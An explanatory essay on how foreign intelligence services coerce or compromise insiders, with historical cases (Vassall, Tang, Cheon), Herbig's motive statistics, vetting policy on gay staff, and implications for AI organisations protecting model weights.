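# Coerced and compromised insiders in AI and intelligence organisations

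## How insiders are coerced, and how often it has been found

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or decisions. Foreign intelligence services look for insiders because an insider can hand over what an outsider would have to break in to get. Gaining information or influence through people rather than by technical means is called human intelligence. For most of the twentieth century, its targets worked in ministries, embassies and armed forces. Companies that build advanced AI systems now also hold things that states want. The American research organisation RAND lists bribery and extortion of employees among the ways to steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

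A compromised insider serves an outside party for any reason, such as money, loyalty or fear. A coerced insider is one who does so because of a threat. Leverage is whatever makes a threat or inducement effective, such as a secret, a debt or a relative the outside party can reach. Distinguishing coerced from willing insiders matters because a coerced insider may come forward if it seems safe, while one acting for money or conviction probably won't.

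Coerced insiders can do two kinds of harm. They can leak secrets, as when a clerk photographs a cable or an engineer copies a file. They can also change the organisation's results, as when a reviewer passes a product that should have failed or an analyst drops a finding from a report. An organisation has output integrity when improper pressure has not altered what it publishes, decides or ships.

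Most writing on espionage is about stealing secrets, and its lessons apply only partly to coercion meant to change a result. A coercer who receives stolen documents knows that the insider obeyed, and the copying cannot be undone. Several people may make a decision together, so a coercer who sees the outcome may still not know what the threatened person argued or how they voted, and colleagues who notice a bad decision can often reverse it. However, a spy usually has to deliver secrets many times over months or years, while one signature can change a result, and a signature given in fear looks the same as one given in good faith.

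### Where leverage comes from

A secret gives a coercer leverage when its owner expects exposure to be worse than obedience. In the 1950s, Soviet intelligence used compromising photographs to coerce John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the US Defense Department, Herbig (2017) reports that coercers of Americans had most often threatened either to reveal a person's homosexuality or to harm relatives living under Communist rule in Eastern Europe. A secret loses most of its leverage if employers, courts and families stop punishing what the person is hiding.

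Debt works mostly as an inducement. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 wanting $50,000 to pay his debts, and nobody had threatened him. Debt becomes a means of coercion when the person applying the pressure is the creditor, or knows about borrowing that the insider has hidden from an employer.

Recruiters can coerce people more directly by threatening them with prosecution. According to BuzzFeed News' *These Cigarette Smugglers Are On The Frontlines Of Russia's Spy Wars*, officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, have offered smugglers on the Estonian-Russian border a choice between a Russian prison and cooperation, with some hope of protection for their smuggling. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes American police agencies similarly overlooking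 informants' offences or softening the consequences in exchange for help. The alleged offence may also be fabricated. An Estonian officer began spying after a fabricated accusation of rape in Russia, according to Breached.Company's second-hand summary of a Swedish study.

Intelligence services can use relatives and property to coerce people who have nothing to hide. Estonia detained a Ukrainian citizen accused of supplying the FSB with anonymous SIM cards. Investigators found that he had taken no money, and Nelli's *Recruitment begins at the border* reports that he acted out of concern for family members and property in Russian-occupied territory. Some states also impose a legal duty to help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so an official can present a request as an obligation and a refusal as an offence.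 This puts the most pressure on people who have family in China or plan to return, but the law's existence does not show how often officials invoke it against people working abroad.

In several of these examples, the coercer's government controls the territory. An FSB officer at a Russian checkpoint can call on police, prosecutors and prisons, whereas a Russian officer in Washington has no such support and risks arrest or expulsion if the target reports the approach. Burkett makes much the same point about American case officers, the intelligence officers who recruit and run sources. A case officer who meets a resentful agent in a foreign country may be breaking local law at the time, and the agent could easily double-cross him. Coercion is therefore likely to be concentrated on people who travel to the coercer's territory or have someone close to them living there.

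### From a favour to a threat

In the better-documented cases the threat comes late, if it comes at all. What comes first is friendly and close to innocent.

Herbig describes Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwanese-born businessman in Louisiana who collected information for a Chinese official. One of his sources, James Fondren, was a retired Air Force officer trying to start a consultancy. Kuo proposed that Fondren write opinion papers on Asian affairs for a friend in Hong Kong, at $800 to $1,500 each. The consultancy never had another client. Fondren later returned to a government post with a Top Secret clearance, which made him eligible to see classified information. He kept writing the papers, and some now drew on classified material.

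Kuo started by taking Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, to restaurants and on trips to Las Vegas, where he paid for Bergersen's gambling. He then asked to see unclassified reports from Bergersen's office, later restricted ones, and finally classified documents. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo putting folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket in a rental car. Bergersen said he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a report. Kuo reassured him that he would only take notes.

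Herbig records no threat by Kuo, who hardly needed to make one because Bergersen had named the danger himself. Each document Bergersen handed over gave Kuo something that could end his career, and gave Bergersen more to lose by going to the security office. A consultant who reports an odd invitation after the first dinner loses an afternoon, but once he has handed over a restricted document, reporting the contact means reporting his own offence.

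Burkett describes the same gradual escalation from the recruiter's side. Once a person has supplied a first piece of non-public information, classically an internal telephone directory, the recruiter can ask for something more closely held and cite the earlier help as a reason. Burkett adds that this need not involve blackmail. People like to appear consistent, so someone who has shared one document is motivated to see the next as more of the same. A small first breach therefore lets the recruiter exploit both the insider's wish to be consistent and their fear.

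Fear can lead an insider to betray more even when the recruiter makes no threat. Ames meant to sell information to the Soviet embassy only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who met him, later wrote that he told Ames his safety was their one concern, then asked how the KGB could protect him without knowing who inside it might inform on him to the CIA. Ames wrote out a list of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. This account comes from Cherkashin's memoir, as quoted by Burkett, and may flatter him. If it is roughly right, Ames came for money but did his worst damage because he was afraid of being caught.

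Other recruiters hide who they are until the target has already done something compromising. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies at the Norwegian Defence University College, told Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* that many people in Ukraine cooperate under pressure. Some have family ties to Russia, and others were first lured into acts that seemed unconnected with Russian intelligence. Handlers then use what the person has done against them. In 2026 the domestic security services of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) described a related pattern in a joint warning. According to ABC News' summary, *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel*, Chinese military intelligence officers pose as recruiters and consultants, advertise jobs for defence or foreign-policy analysts, and then press candidates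 for non-public information. The candidate thinks the first improper act is a work sample. The Canadian service's own notice, CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), lists former as well as serving officials and soldiers among the targets.

### MICE and RASCLS

Intelligence officers have long sorted the motives of spies under the mnemonic MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego, or sometimes excitement. Burkett, writing for the CIA officers who recruit foreign agents, argues that the scheme is no longer useful. It treats an agent as a set of weaknesses, which leads recruiters to look for a means of control, such as the power to cut off payments. It also gives a single label to people with mixed motives. Burkett's examples include Ames and Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who sold secrets to the CIA in the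 1950s. Popov needed money, but his American case officer also reminded him strongly of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime.

Burkett's replacement is RASCLS, taken from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion. The letters stand for:

- reciprocation: people feel bound to return a favour, even a trivial one
- authority: they defer to someone who seems to have a powerful body behind him
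- scarcity: they value an offer more when it may soon disappear
- commitment and consistency: having taken a position, they act so as to stay in line with it
- liking: they say yes more readily to people who resemble and appreciate them
- social proof: they take their cue from what others in the same position have done

Burkett illustrates commitment with an account from the Korean War, in which Chinese interrogators used neither torture nor bribes to get some captured American airmen to confess on film to dropping germ bombs. They had prisoners concede in writing that life in the United States was imperfect, then expand on and defend what they had written. Some believed for a time that their false confessions were true.

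Burkett writes that people coerced into spying "rarely make ideal agents" because they are angry and do just enough to avoid punishment. CIA training discourages the practice. This is a professional's judgement based on one service, not on a count of recruitments. It also assumes that the recruiter wants years of willing work. Someone who wants to change a single result may need only the minimum that a frightened person will do, so the argument is less reassuring for an organisation worried about manipulated decisions than for one worried about stolen files.

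RASCLS is less well supported as a general theory than Burkett suggests. Cialdini's experiments concerned ordinary requests, and Burkett applies the findings to espionage by redescribing famous cases in RASCLS terms. Herbig, who discusses the article, is more careful, noting that a favour may prompt a favour in return without leading anyone to treason. RASCLS also differs from MICE in that it describes how a recruiter gets a person to agree, whereas MICE classifies the person's reasons for agreeing. A security officer who replaced MICE with RASCLS would gain a good description of the friendly early stages of recruitment but lose the category that covers threats.

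### Herbig's figures for 209 Americans

Herbig's study draws on a database that the Defense Department's personnel security research centre has kept for about thirty years. It covers 209 Americans who began espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Coders worked from press reports, books and scholarly articles, and assigned each person either a sole motive or a ranked set of motives. Herbig counted the motives twice, first by each person's sole or primary motive and then by every motive that played a part.

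| Began spying | People | Coercion sole or primary | Money sole or primary | Divided loyalties sole or primary | Coercion at any strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 (7%) | 30 (44%) | 15 (22%) | 7 of 100 motives |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 47 (63%) | 13 (18%) | 2 of 129 motives |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 25 (37%) | 24 (35%) | 2 of 134 motives |

Coercion, which for Herbig includes blackmail, was never a common motive and later became very rare. It was a motive, strong or weak, for eleven of the 209 people, or about 5%. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States, became almost as common a motive as money.

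Herbig attributes the decline of coercion to the loss, from the 1990s, of the two pressures that had worked best. The Iron Curtain fell, so hostile governments no longer had Americans' relatives behind it in their power, and American society grew more accepting of homosexuality. Both changes surely mattered, but coercion had already dropped to zero as a main motive among those who began spying in the 1980s, and the Iron Curtain stood for almost all of that decade. Part of the explanation may be the influx Herbig notes in the 1980s of young servicemen, many of them unsuccessful, who hoped to sell secrets. Such volunteers increase the number of spies counted but give little indication of how often foreign services threatened anyone.

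The same difficulty affects the most recent group. Of its 67 members, 60% volunteered. Family or friends recruited two-fifths of the rest, which leaves about 16 people recruited by a foreign intelligence service, and these are the people the service had the best opportunity to threaten. If such services coerced one recruit in ten, a group of 16 would include no coerced recruits nearly one time in five. The zero in the table is therefore much weaker evidence than "0 of 67" makes it look. The group is also more varied. 22% of its members did something other than classic espionage, such as leaking to the press or breaking export controls, and a foreign service has little reason to threaten a leaker.

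Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective, since the coders worked from documents and interviewed nobody, and warns that spies who have been caught tend to view their past favourably. The figures could therefore overstate or understate coercion. A defendant has good reason to plead duress. But someone with parents in the country he helped might describe his motive as love of that country when it was partly fear for them, and a coder would record it as divided loyalties. Some of the rise in divided loyalties could therefore reflect pressure on families. Nothing in the study shows that it does, and Herbig offers other reasons for the rise: easier travel and communication, more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs, and the wider range of offences included in the later figures.

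The largest gap is that the database includes only offenders whom the authorities identified. It omits people who reported a threat instead of giving in, because they committed no offence, and people who gave in but were never detected. The figures therefore show only that, among Americans known to have spied, few did so mainly because of a threat. Estimating how likely a threatened insider is to give in would require a count of threats. The figures also do not cover output integrity, because people enter the database for passing information or trying to, so an official who changed a recommendation out of fear but passed nothing to anyone would not be included.

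### Evidence from Europe since 2008

The newest comparable study, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Spies Among Us* (2026), examines 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. It covers 20 countries and draws on open sources and interviews with prosecutors and journalists, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. Russia was behind 47 of the cases, and more than half of those convicted received money. *Spies Among Us* keeps the MICE headings and finds that some recruits acted under coercion, often involving threats, which shows that coercion continued after the Cold War. Science Norway reports this finding without giving a number.

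Convictions are an uneven measure, though. According to ICDS's *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019), Estonia, with 1.3 million people, convicted 20 Russian spies between 2009 and 2019, while much larger NATO countries convicted very few. The Estonian think tank credits the law, the skill of the investigators and the will to prosecute. European totals therefore overrepresent the countries that bring cases, which happen to be next to Russia, where its services can most easily pressure people.

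Recent reports from Estonia suggest that the pressure continues. Estonia detained a record number of Russian agents in 2025, and its officials warn that Russian officers profile travellers at border crossings and sometimes propose cooperation on the spot, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Record number of Russian agents detained in Estonia in 2025* (2026). An Estonian official told The Washington Times (2026) that Moscow is recruiting more of the local population through blackmail and coercion. But many of the people in these accounts are smugglers, SIM-card suppliers and travellers rather than insiders, and most of them have no security clearance. In the Swedish article *Infiltration av säkerhetskänslig verksamhet* (2026), Holmgren describes disposable agents, recruited through criminal networks, working alongside traditional insiders. Threats may suit that sort of work better, since the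 task is short and nobody needs the agent's goodwill afterwards.

### AI in finding and approaching targets

Finding leverage over an insider used to take an intelligence officer's time. The Five Eyes warning shows how far online recruitment had already reduced that work. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports thousands of adverts. Adverts also reduce the need to sort through targets, because people with something to sell identify themselves by replying.

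AI could make recruitment even easier. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, argues that AI systems can now assist at every stage. They can search large datasets for people with useful access and a grievance or vulnerability, draw up psychological profiles from what those people have left online, and keep up hundreds of friendly conversations at once under invented personas. SCSP expects China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to use such tools to look for recruits inside the American government.

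The SCSP report is mostly forecast. It is based on workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry, and it opens with an invented scenario set in 2028. SCSP wants American agencies to adopt the same tools, which gives it a reason to describe them as powerful. The report is also inconsistent on the central question. It says AI can build rapport and trust over long exchanges, but a few pages later it says no algorithm can build the trust that leads someone to betray a country.

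The second claim matters less for coercion than for friendly recruitment, because a threat doesn't depend on trust. The hardest part was learning that a particular engineer had an undisclosed debt or a brother living within a foreign service's reach, and AI makes it easier to search leaked and purchased data for such details. Foreign services could then find it worthwhile to study people they would once have ignored, such as a mid-level employee authorised to approve a release. Carrying out the threat would still require someone with real power over the debt or the brother.

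## John Vassall: blackmail of a British embassy clerk, 1954–1962

John Vassall was a clerk in the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy. In 1955 Soviet intelligence officers threatened to expose him as a gay man, and he passed them naval secrets, with one long break, until his arrest in 1962. The case is one of the best-documented examples of a coerced insider, though most of the detail about the threat comes from Vassall's own confession and his 1975 autobiography. Britain responded by tightening a vetting system that already counted homosexuality against a person. Critics argued that laws and rules penalising homosexuality had given the blackmailers their power.

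### The trap in Moscow

In January 1954 a selection board chose Vassall, then 29, for a clerical post in the naval attaché's office at the British embassy in Moscow. Dunton (2019) said in *The Scandalous Case of John Vassall*, a talk at Britain's National Archives, that the post did not require positive vetting, the fuller background check Britain had introduced two years earlier. Vassall later said he had been desperately lonely in his first months. Sigmund Mikhailski, a Polish member of the embassy's local staff, helped with theatre tickets and introductions.

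Mikhailski worked for Soviet intelligence. Older embassy employees guessed this, according to *Sin Along with Sig*, Time's account of the official inquiry into the case. But they reasoned that any replacement would probably be a spy too, because the embassy had to hire local staff through a Soviet agency.

Mikhailski introduced Vassall to several Russian men, and in 1954 one of them took him to a private dinner at a Moscow hotel. By his own account, he became barely able to stand. The others told him to undress, three men joined him on a bed, and someone took photographs. Years later, someone suggested to him that the wine must have been drugged. Nothing more happened until March 1955, when he went to a flat with a Soviet officer. Men in dark overcoats interrupted them, questioned him for hours and showed him the photographs.

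The blackmailers told Vassall that he had committed a grave crime under Soviet law and that they could send the photographs to the embassy, the newspapers and his family. They also threatened to strip him of diplomatic immunity and put him on trial, according to The Independent's *Secrets revealed of gay 'honey trap' that made spy of Vassall*. He refused to sign a confession but agreed to return the next evening. At that meeting they asked only that he come for a chat every three weeks.

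At first, Vassall's handlers asked him which colleagues he liked and disliked. Over the summer they began to press him for papers. The Lord Chancellor told the House of Lords that Vassall gave in around September 1955, according to Hansard (1963), the official report of parliamentary debates. Just before Christmas, the handlers gave him a cigarette box containing a large sum in roubles.

### Espionage in London, arrest and sentence

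Vassall had imagined that leaving Moscow would end his troubles. Before he left in 1956, his handlers introduced him to a man called Gregory and set a date for them to meet in London. Vassall kept the appointment. By then he was working in the office of the Director of Naval Intelligence, and he brought secret documents to Gregory, who took them away to be copied and then returned them.

Vassall later spent about two years as assistant private secretary to Thomas Galbraith, a junior minister, handling parliamentary business that was of little interest to the Russians. In 1959 he moved to the Admiralty's military branch, where he saw papers that interested them a great deal. In January 1961, after British police had broken up the Portland ring, another group spying on the navy, his handlers told him to stop. They put him back to work early in 1962.

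From about March 1962, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, received information pointing to a spy, apparently from a KGB defector. It suspected Vassall by June. According to The National Archives' *Spies, social climbers and suspicious stories from the files of MI5*, MI5 files released in 2022 describe officers watching his flat, intercepting his post and bugging his telephone. Police arrested him on 12 September. He talked until the early hours and told them where to find two cameras and rolls of film in a hidden compartment in a bookcase. In October he pleaded guilty to four charges. The judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he served ten.

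How much harm Vassall did is still unclear. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament only that Vassall had disclosed certain classified documents, and a critic in the Commons accused the government of playing the case down (Hansard, 1962). Dunton has not yet seen a document that specifies the secrets Vassall gave away. Much of Vassall's routine work had a low classification. But he sometimes stood in as personal assistant to the head of his section, and in his last weeks he used that position to photograph far more important material, some of it top secret.

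### Why the threat worked

Sex between men was a crime in the Soviet Union and, until 1967, in Britain, so Vassall had good reason to expect that exposure would ruin him. The Conservative historian Lexden writes that after Vassall's arrest, the careers of several civil servants, diplomats and officers were damaged or ruined merely because they had slept with him, although none of them had compromised security. Galbraith had only written him friendly letters about such things as office carpets, but newspapers read a love affair into them and Galbraith resigned. The inquiry later cleared him.

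Vassall was also on Soviet territory, where the officers could keep him from leaving and, he believed, send him to a Russian prison. The prison threat may have been partly bluff, because an embassy employee's immunity normally belongs to the government that sends him abroad. The host country can expel him but cannot waive his immunity alone. A security officer could have explained this in a few minutes, but Vassall told nobody about the blackmail. He wrote that the ambassador was "the very last person" he could have gone to, and he found the naval attaché no easier to approach.

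Other people Mikhailski targeted avoided spying for the Soviets. Time reports that he tried to blackmail three more Britons over black-market trading and drew at least two employees of other Western embassies into homosexual encounters. All five refused to spy, and their governments hurried them home. A British secretary whom he tried to seduce guessed his purpose and reported him. So the method failed more often than it worked, because the targets' governments could remove them from Soviet reach within days.

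Vassall may not have been able to do the same. The three Britons had broken currency and trading rules, and the targets with a sexual secret worked for other countries. The inquiry's findings, as reported, don't show how the British embassy would have treated a gay clerk who came forward in 1955. If its managers had told staff in advance that anyone caught in such a trap would go home without prosecution, Vassall would at least have had a known alternative to the KGB's offer.

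The embassy had one warning about Vassall, a minute that the military attaché wrote on 13 January 1956. The Radcliffe Tribunal, the judicial inquiry into the case, concluded that the minute should have led someone to question him directly. Nobody did, and the tribunal divided the blame among the senior staff. Questioning might have exposed him, but he had been handing over papers for about four months by then, so an honest answer would have meant admitting to espionage. The previous spring would have been a better time to ask, because he had not yet passed on any secrets.

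The tribunal concluded that no reasonable security arrangements could by themselves have detected Vassall later, which makes the lack of a way for him to come forward look more important. The government's remedies mostly did not address this. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told the Commons that junior staff for service attachés would now come from the armed forces, that embassies would report security concerns promptly and that tours should stay fairly short. These measures, set out in Hansard (1963), improved supervision but did little for someone with a secret. The forces restricted service by gay men and women until 2000, so a gay serviceman in Vassall's post would have had as much to hide.

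### Coercion and payment

At the sentencing, the Lord Chief Justice told Vassall that one compelling reason for his conduct was "pure, selfish greed". Newspapers wrote about his thirty suits. He earned roughly £700 a year, paid £500 of it in rent for a flat in Dolphin Square, and took holidays in Capri and Egypt. His colleagues assumed he had private means. The historian Patrick Higgins, whom Dunton quotes, thought that the photographs gave the Russians their opportunity but that social ambition and resentment of his superiors made Vassall a spy.

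The order of events suggests that greed was not the cause. Vassall was threatened in March 1955, handed over the first documents around September and received the first money in December. He wrote that he was afraid to refuse the money. Accepting it gave the KGB a second thing to reveal and made it much harder for him to present himself as a victim, as the judge's remark shows.

Money better explains why he continued, and affection may too. His handlers talked sympathetically with him about homosexuality, which nobody in authority at the embassy had done, and Gregory assured him that the information served the cause of peace. The National Archives reports that when MI5 officers interviewed him in 1971, after nine years in custody, he still greatly admired one of his controllers and placed great value on having been understood.

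The tribunal thought that a more adventurous spy than Vassall could easily have obtained a great deal more secret material in the military branch, which fits Burkett's picture of the coerced agent who does the minimum. But in August 1962 Vassall used his temporary access to photograph papers well above his usual level, which an agent doing the minimum would not have done.

The threat also changed. In 1955 Vassall feared what the KGB could do with the photographs. By 1957 or 1958 he was living in London, where the KGB could not arrest him, and the most damaging thing it could reveal was that he had been spying for it. Herbig's coders would have had trouble ranking his motives, because the order of importance probably changed between 1955 and 1962. Making the original secret less damaging therefore protects an insider only until the first serious breach. After that, the organisation has to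 offer something else, such as leniency for an early confession.

### The case for excluding gay staff

Officials in Britain and the United States had concluded well before Vassall's arrest that gay people were a security risk. In 1950 a US Senate subcommittee published the *Interim Report on Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government*. One of the subcommittee's stated aims was to consider why employing gay people was undesirable, so it assumed much of what it might have tested. A presidential order of 1953 made "sexual perversion" a ground for removal from federal service. In Britain, a conference of senior politicians declared in 1956 that departments had a duty to find out about serious failings, which it said included drunkenness, drug addiction and homosexuality.

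After the Vassall case, Britain extended positive vetting to many more posts. A gay candidate for a diplomatic job in Eastern Europe could expect a veto, and one who failed vetting could not reach the senior posts that required knowledge of secrets. MI5 officers put much effort into working out which of Vassall's acquaintances in government service were gay.

The policy would have kept those photographs out of the KGB's hands if the selection board had known Vassall was homosexual and sent one of the other 39 applicants. But the board did not know, and could hardly have found out. The tribunal asked many of his colleagues and decided that he had no office reputation for homosexuality, though according to Time some at the embassy mocked him as "Vera". A ban that depends on detection removes people who are open or careless, and leaves those who hide successfully with a job to lose if anyone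 finds out. It also does nothing about the black-market traders, whom Mikhailski tried to blackmail in much the same way.

The official evidence never gave the policy much support. In 1957, a US Navy board examined the question in what became known as the Crittenden report. The board found no sound factual basis for the idea that gay people "necessarily pose a security risk", in a passage quoted by Daily Kos' *The Crittenden Report*. It thought that some were quite good risks and gave the example of eight enlisted men at one station. This refutes the claim that gay people are necessarily a risk, but eight men are too few to show how a larger group would respond to blackmail.

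Herek (1990), in *Gay People and Government Security Clearances*, reviewed the social science on the main justifications for denying clearances. He concluded that lesbians and gay men were no more likely than heterosexuals to be psychologically unstable or to have a personality disorder. This undercuts one reason officials had given for excluding them. The Vassall case involved another reason, the risk of blackmail, since a psychologically stable person can still face ruin if a secret comes out.

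*Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991), a study by the Defense Department's own researchers, concluded that gay people were no greater security risk than heterosexuals, provided they could safely disclose their homosexuality. The department had rejected an earlier study with similar findings, which Sarbin co-wrote, calling it unresponsive to the original request, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

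The research centre that published Sarbin's work had recorded 117 American espionage cases between 1945 and 1991, six of which involved gay people. According to *Security Clearances* (1995), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, none of the six spied for fear of exposure. Five had volunteered, and a heterosexual friend had recruited the other. This is stronger evidence than it looks, because for much of the period the ban meant that the gay people who kept their jobs were mainly those hiding their sexuality, whom a blackmailer would want. Still, nobody knew how many gay people held clearances, so the figures give no rate. They are also hard to reconcile with Herbig's count, which includes a few Americans who were threatened with exposure, though the number is tiny on either count.

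### Removing the penalty

While the newspapers were attacking Vassall, a columnist in the Daily Herald called for the repeal of "this Law Which Breeds Blackmail". Lexden makes a similar argument today, that the affair could have been avoided if the government had acted on the 1957 Wolfenden Report, which recommended decriminalising sex between consenting men. But the report came too late to prevent it, because the KGB had trapped Vassall in 1955 and he had already been spying for two years. Reform before 1955 might have saved him, but only if his employer had changed its rules too.

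Events after 1967 show why that condition matters. Parliament decriminalised sex between men that year, but the government's Personnel Security Committee considered the change and kept its restrictions. For another 24 years, gay British officials had little to fear from the police but a good deal to fear from the vetting office, so their employer had become one of the main sources of the leverage it was trying to guard against.

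American rules produced a similar result. AFSA's *Gays in the Foreign Service* recounts that the Civil Service Commission barred dismissal for sexual orientation in the 1970s, but exclusionary policies remained for people with clearances. The Defense Department's procedures treated concealment as a danger. Employees did not have to volunteer that they were gay, but they could lose a clearance for hiding it from relatives or co-workers. GAO reviewed eight cases from before 1991 in which people said they had lost clearances because of their sexual orientation, and judged that the reason appeared to be concealment. A rule against concealment makes sense if disclosure is safe, but employees who disclosed that they were gay had reason to expect a long and intrusive investigation.

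American agencies began to change their practice in about 1991, and in July of that year a British government circular announced that homosexuality no longer barred anyone from full clearance. GAO then looked for evidence that American agencies were still applying the ban. It asked for complaints through more than 30 gay and lesbian publications, spoke to lawyers and examined 129 of the 2,526 clearances that eight agencies had denied, revoked or suspended in the 1993 fiscal year. It found no denials because of sexual orientation since 1991, though some applicants still complained of slow investigations and needless questions.

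Herbig's figures show no wave of blackmail after the bans ended, so the bans were probably not holding one back. The figures don't prove that repeal reduced blackmail either, because coercion had already vanished as a main motive in the 1980s, when the restrictions were still in force. This suggests that ending exclusion did little or no harm to security, but the claim that it made people safer rests mainly on reasoning about how blackmail works.

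An employer can withdraw only the penalties it controls. In 1955 the British government could have promised Vassall his job and, with a change in the law, freedom from prosecution at home. It could not control Soviet courts or what his father, a clergyman, would think of the photographs. Someone whose family would disown them, or who is hiding an affair from a spouse, can still be threatened however tolerant their employer is. But the employer can make sure that such a person loses nothing at work by reporting the threat on the day it arrives.

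## Relatives abroad: pressure through family and the US clearance rules

Governments could remove much of a blackmailer's leverage over gay staff by ending their own penalties for homosexuality. They can do far less for an employee whose parents live in another country. That country's security service can visit the parents, pay them or stop them from travelling, even if the employee has done nothing wrong.

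The United States handles this risk mainly through security clearances. Officials examine an applicant's foreign relatives before granting a clearance, and the holder must then report foreign contacts and approaches. Most AI researchers hold no clearance, so their employers have to decide how much of this system to copy.

### Yuanjun Tang and the visit home

Yuanjun Tang took part in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and went to prison in China for his activism. He escaped to Taiwan in 2002 and then received asylum in the United States. In New York he led a pro-democracy nonprofit and organised monthly protests outside the Chinese consulate. This work made him an insider in the exile movement, with access to its members' names, plans and private conversations. US prosecutors charged him in August 2024 with acting as an illegal agent of China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US charges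 former democracy activist with spying for China* (2024).

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Yuanjun Tang*, Tang's recruitment began with his wish to see his family. As a known dissident, he could not travel freely to mainland China. Around 2018 he began looking for a way to visit, and an acquaintance put him in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency.

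In 2019 the officer asked about immigration lawyers and how dissidents obtained asylum, and Tang sent him the business cards of at least ten lawyers. The officer later asked about the speakers at a Tiananmen anniversary event and the finances of a dissident running for Congress. In 2021 Tang helped him use an American telephone number to join a group chat of about 140 people. Tang met MSS officers in Macau in 2019 and 2023 and on the mainland in 2022, about four years after the first contact.

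The complaint alleges that the MSS paid Tang's relatives, not that it threatened them. On this evidence, Tang was a compromised insider but was not coerced. The MSS had little need for threats, because the Chinese state controlled access to what he wanted. The payments may also have made it harder for him to stop, since his relatives would have lost money and might have attracted unwelcome attention.

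Tang pleaded guilty in September 2025 to conspiring to act as an unregistered agent, which carries a maximum sentence of five years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Queens Man Pleads Guilty To Participating In A Conspiracy*). Prosecutors asked for the maximum. In November 2026 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation (Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US*).

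Tang's lawyer told the court that Tang had desperately wanted to see his ailing parents and his brother, and had not known that his contact was a spy until he reached China. By then his mother and brother were dead. According to the complaint, however, Tang believed from the start that he was dealing with an intelligence officer. The complaint supports the family motive, but the FBI agent who wrote it relied partly on Tang's own statements. Family also can't be the whole explanation, because prosecutors said Tang received about $4,200 a year for his work.

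Four people told the court they believed Tang's spying had harmed them, and several thought relatives in China had died suspiciously. The judge said such claims could not be proven. The complaint describes a smaller but better-documented incident. The email account Tang shared with the officer held screenshots of one dissident's criticisms of the Communist Party. In June 2023 the Chinese government told a member of that dissident's family that the dissident should stop criticising the Party. The complaint does not show that the screenshots prompted this warning. If they did, the MSS used information from Tang, whom it had recruited through his family, to put pressure on another family.

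The FBI contacted Tang that same month to warn him that his phone probably contained Chinese malware, and he confessed. The phone also held the FBI's Chinese-language guide to recognising and reporting intimidation by foreign governments. He may have saved it to send to his handler, but he evidently had access to advice on reporting. Unlike the MSS, the FBI could not have offered him a visit home.

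### A South Korean intelligence employee detained in Yanji

Cheon, a civilian team leader in South Korean military intelligence, claimed that he had faced a direct threat. In April 2017 he flew to Yanji, in north-eastern China, to contact a network he had built there, and Chinese authorities detained him at the airport, according to Asia Business Daily. He told military prosecutors that they had offered him a chance to work for a Chinese agent in exchange for his family's safety, according to The Korea Daily's *Official accused of leaking info on secret agents confesses*.

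Cheon leaked 30 pieces of classified information, including a list of undercover agents. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld his 20-year sentence in January 2026, according to The Financial News (2026).

The only evidence of the threat is Cheon's own account. Asia Business Daily reports that he asked his contact for money about 40 times, which suggests that he wasn't just obeying reluctantly. But Vassall's case shows that someone can start spying out of fear and continue for money, so the requests don't prove that Cheon invented the threat.

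Cheon's employer may have had a long time to find out what had happened in Yanji. He said he began selling secrets in 2017, but prosecutors could confirm payments only from 2019 and leaks only from June 2022. If he did not start immediately, a routine interview after his return might have caught the problem before he committed any offence. The interviewer could have asked whether foreign officials had detained him or made him an offer, and promised that a truthful answer would not end his career.

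The leak came to light by accident when, according to the South China Morning Post, South Korean hackers found the file on the computer of a suspected informant for North Korea. Some undercover agents had to hurry home and abandon networks that had taken years to build.

### Exit bans

An exit ban is an order that stops someone leaving a country. China's exit and entry law allows bans on foreigners who are criminal suspects or whom a court has ordered to stay because of an unresolved civil case. The counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, also lets state security officials keep Chinese citizens in the country if they judge that those citizens might endanger national security once abroad. Travellers may learn of a ban only at the airport and often don't know when it will end.

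Chinese authorities have used exit bans against relatives of people they wanted. In 2018 they stopped two American siblings from leaving China after a family visit, while seeking the return of the siblings' father, a former bank executive whom China accused of fraud. The siblings said officers told them they were not under investigation. The two could not leave until September 2021.

In July 2025 the US State Department confirmed that China had also imposed an exit ban on a US government employee, who worked for the Patent and Trademark Office and was there on a private trip. No public evidence shows that Chinese officers tried to recruit him or the siblings. But an exit ban gives an intelligence service time with someone who can't leave the country, and both Tang and Cheon met Chinese officers on territory that China controlled.

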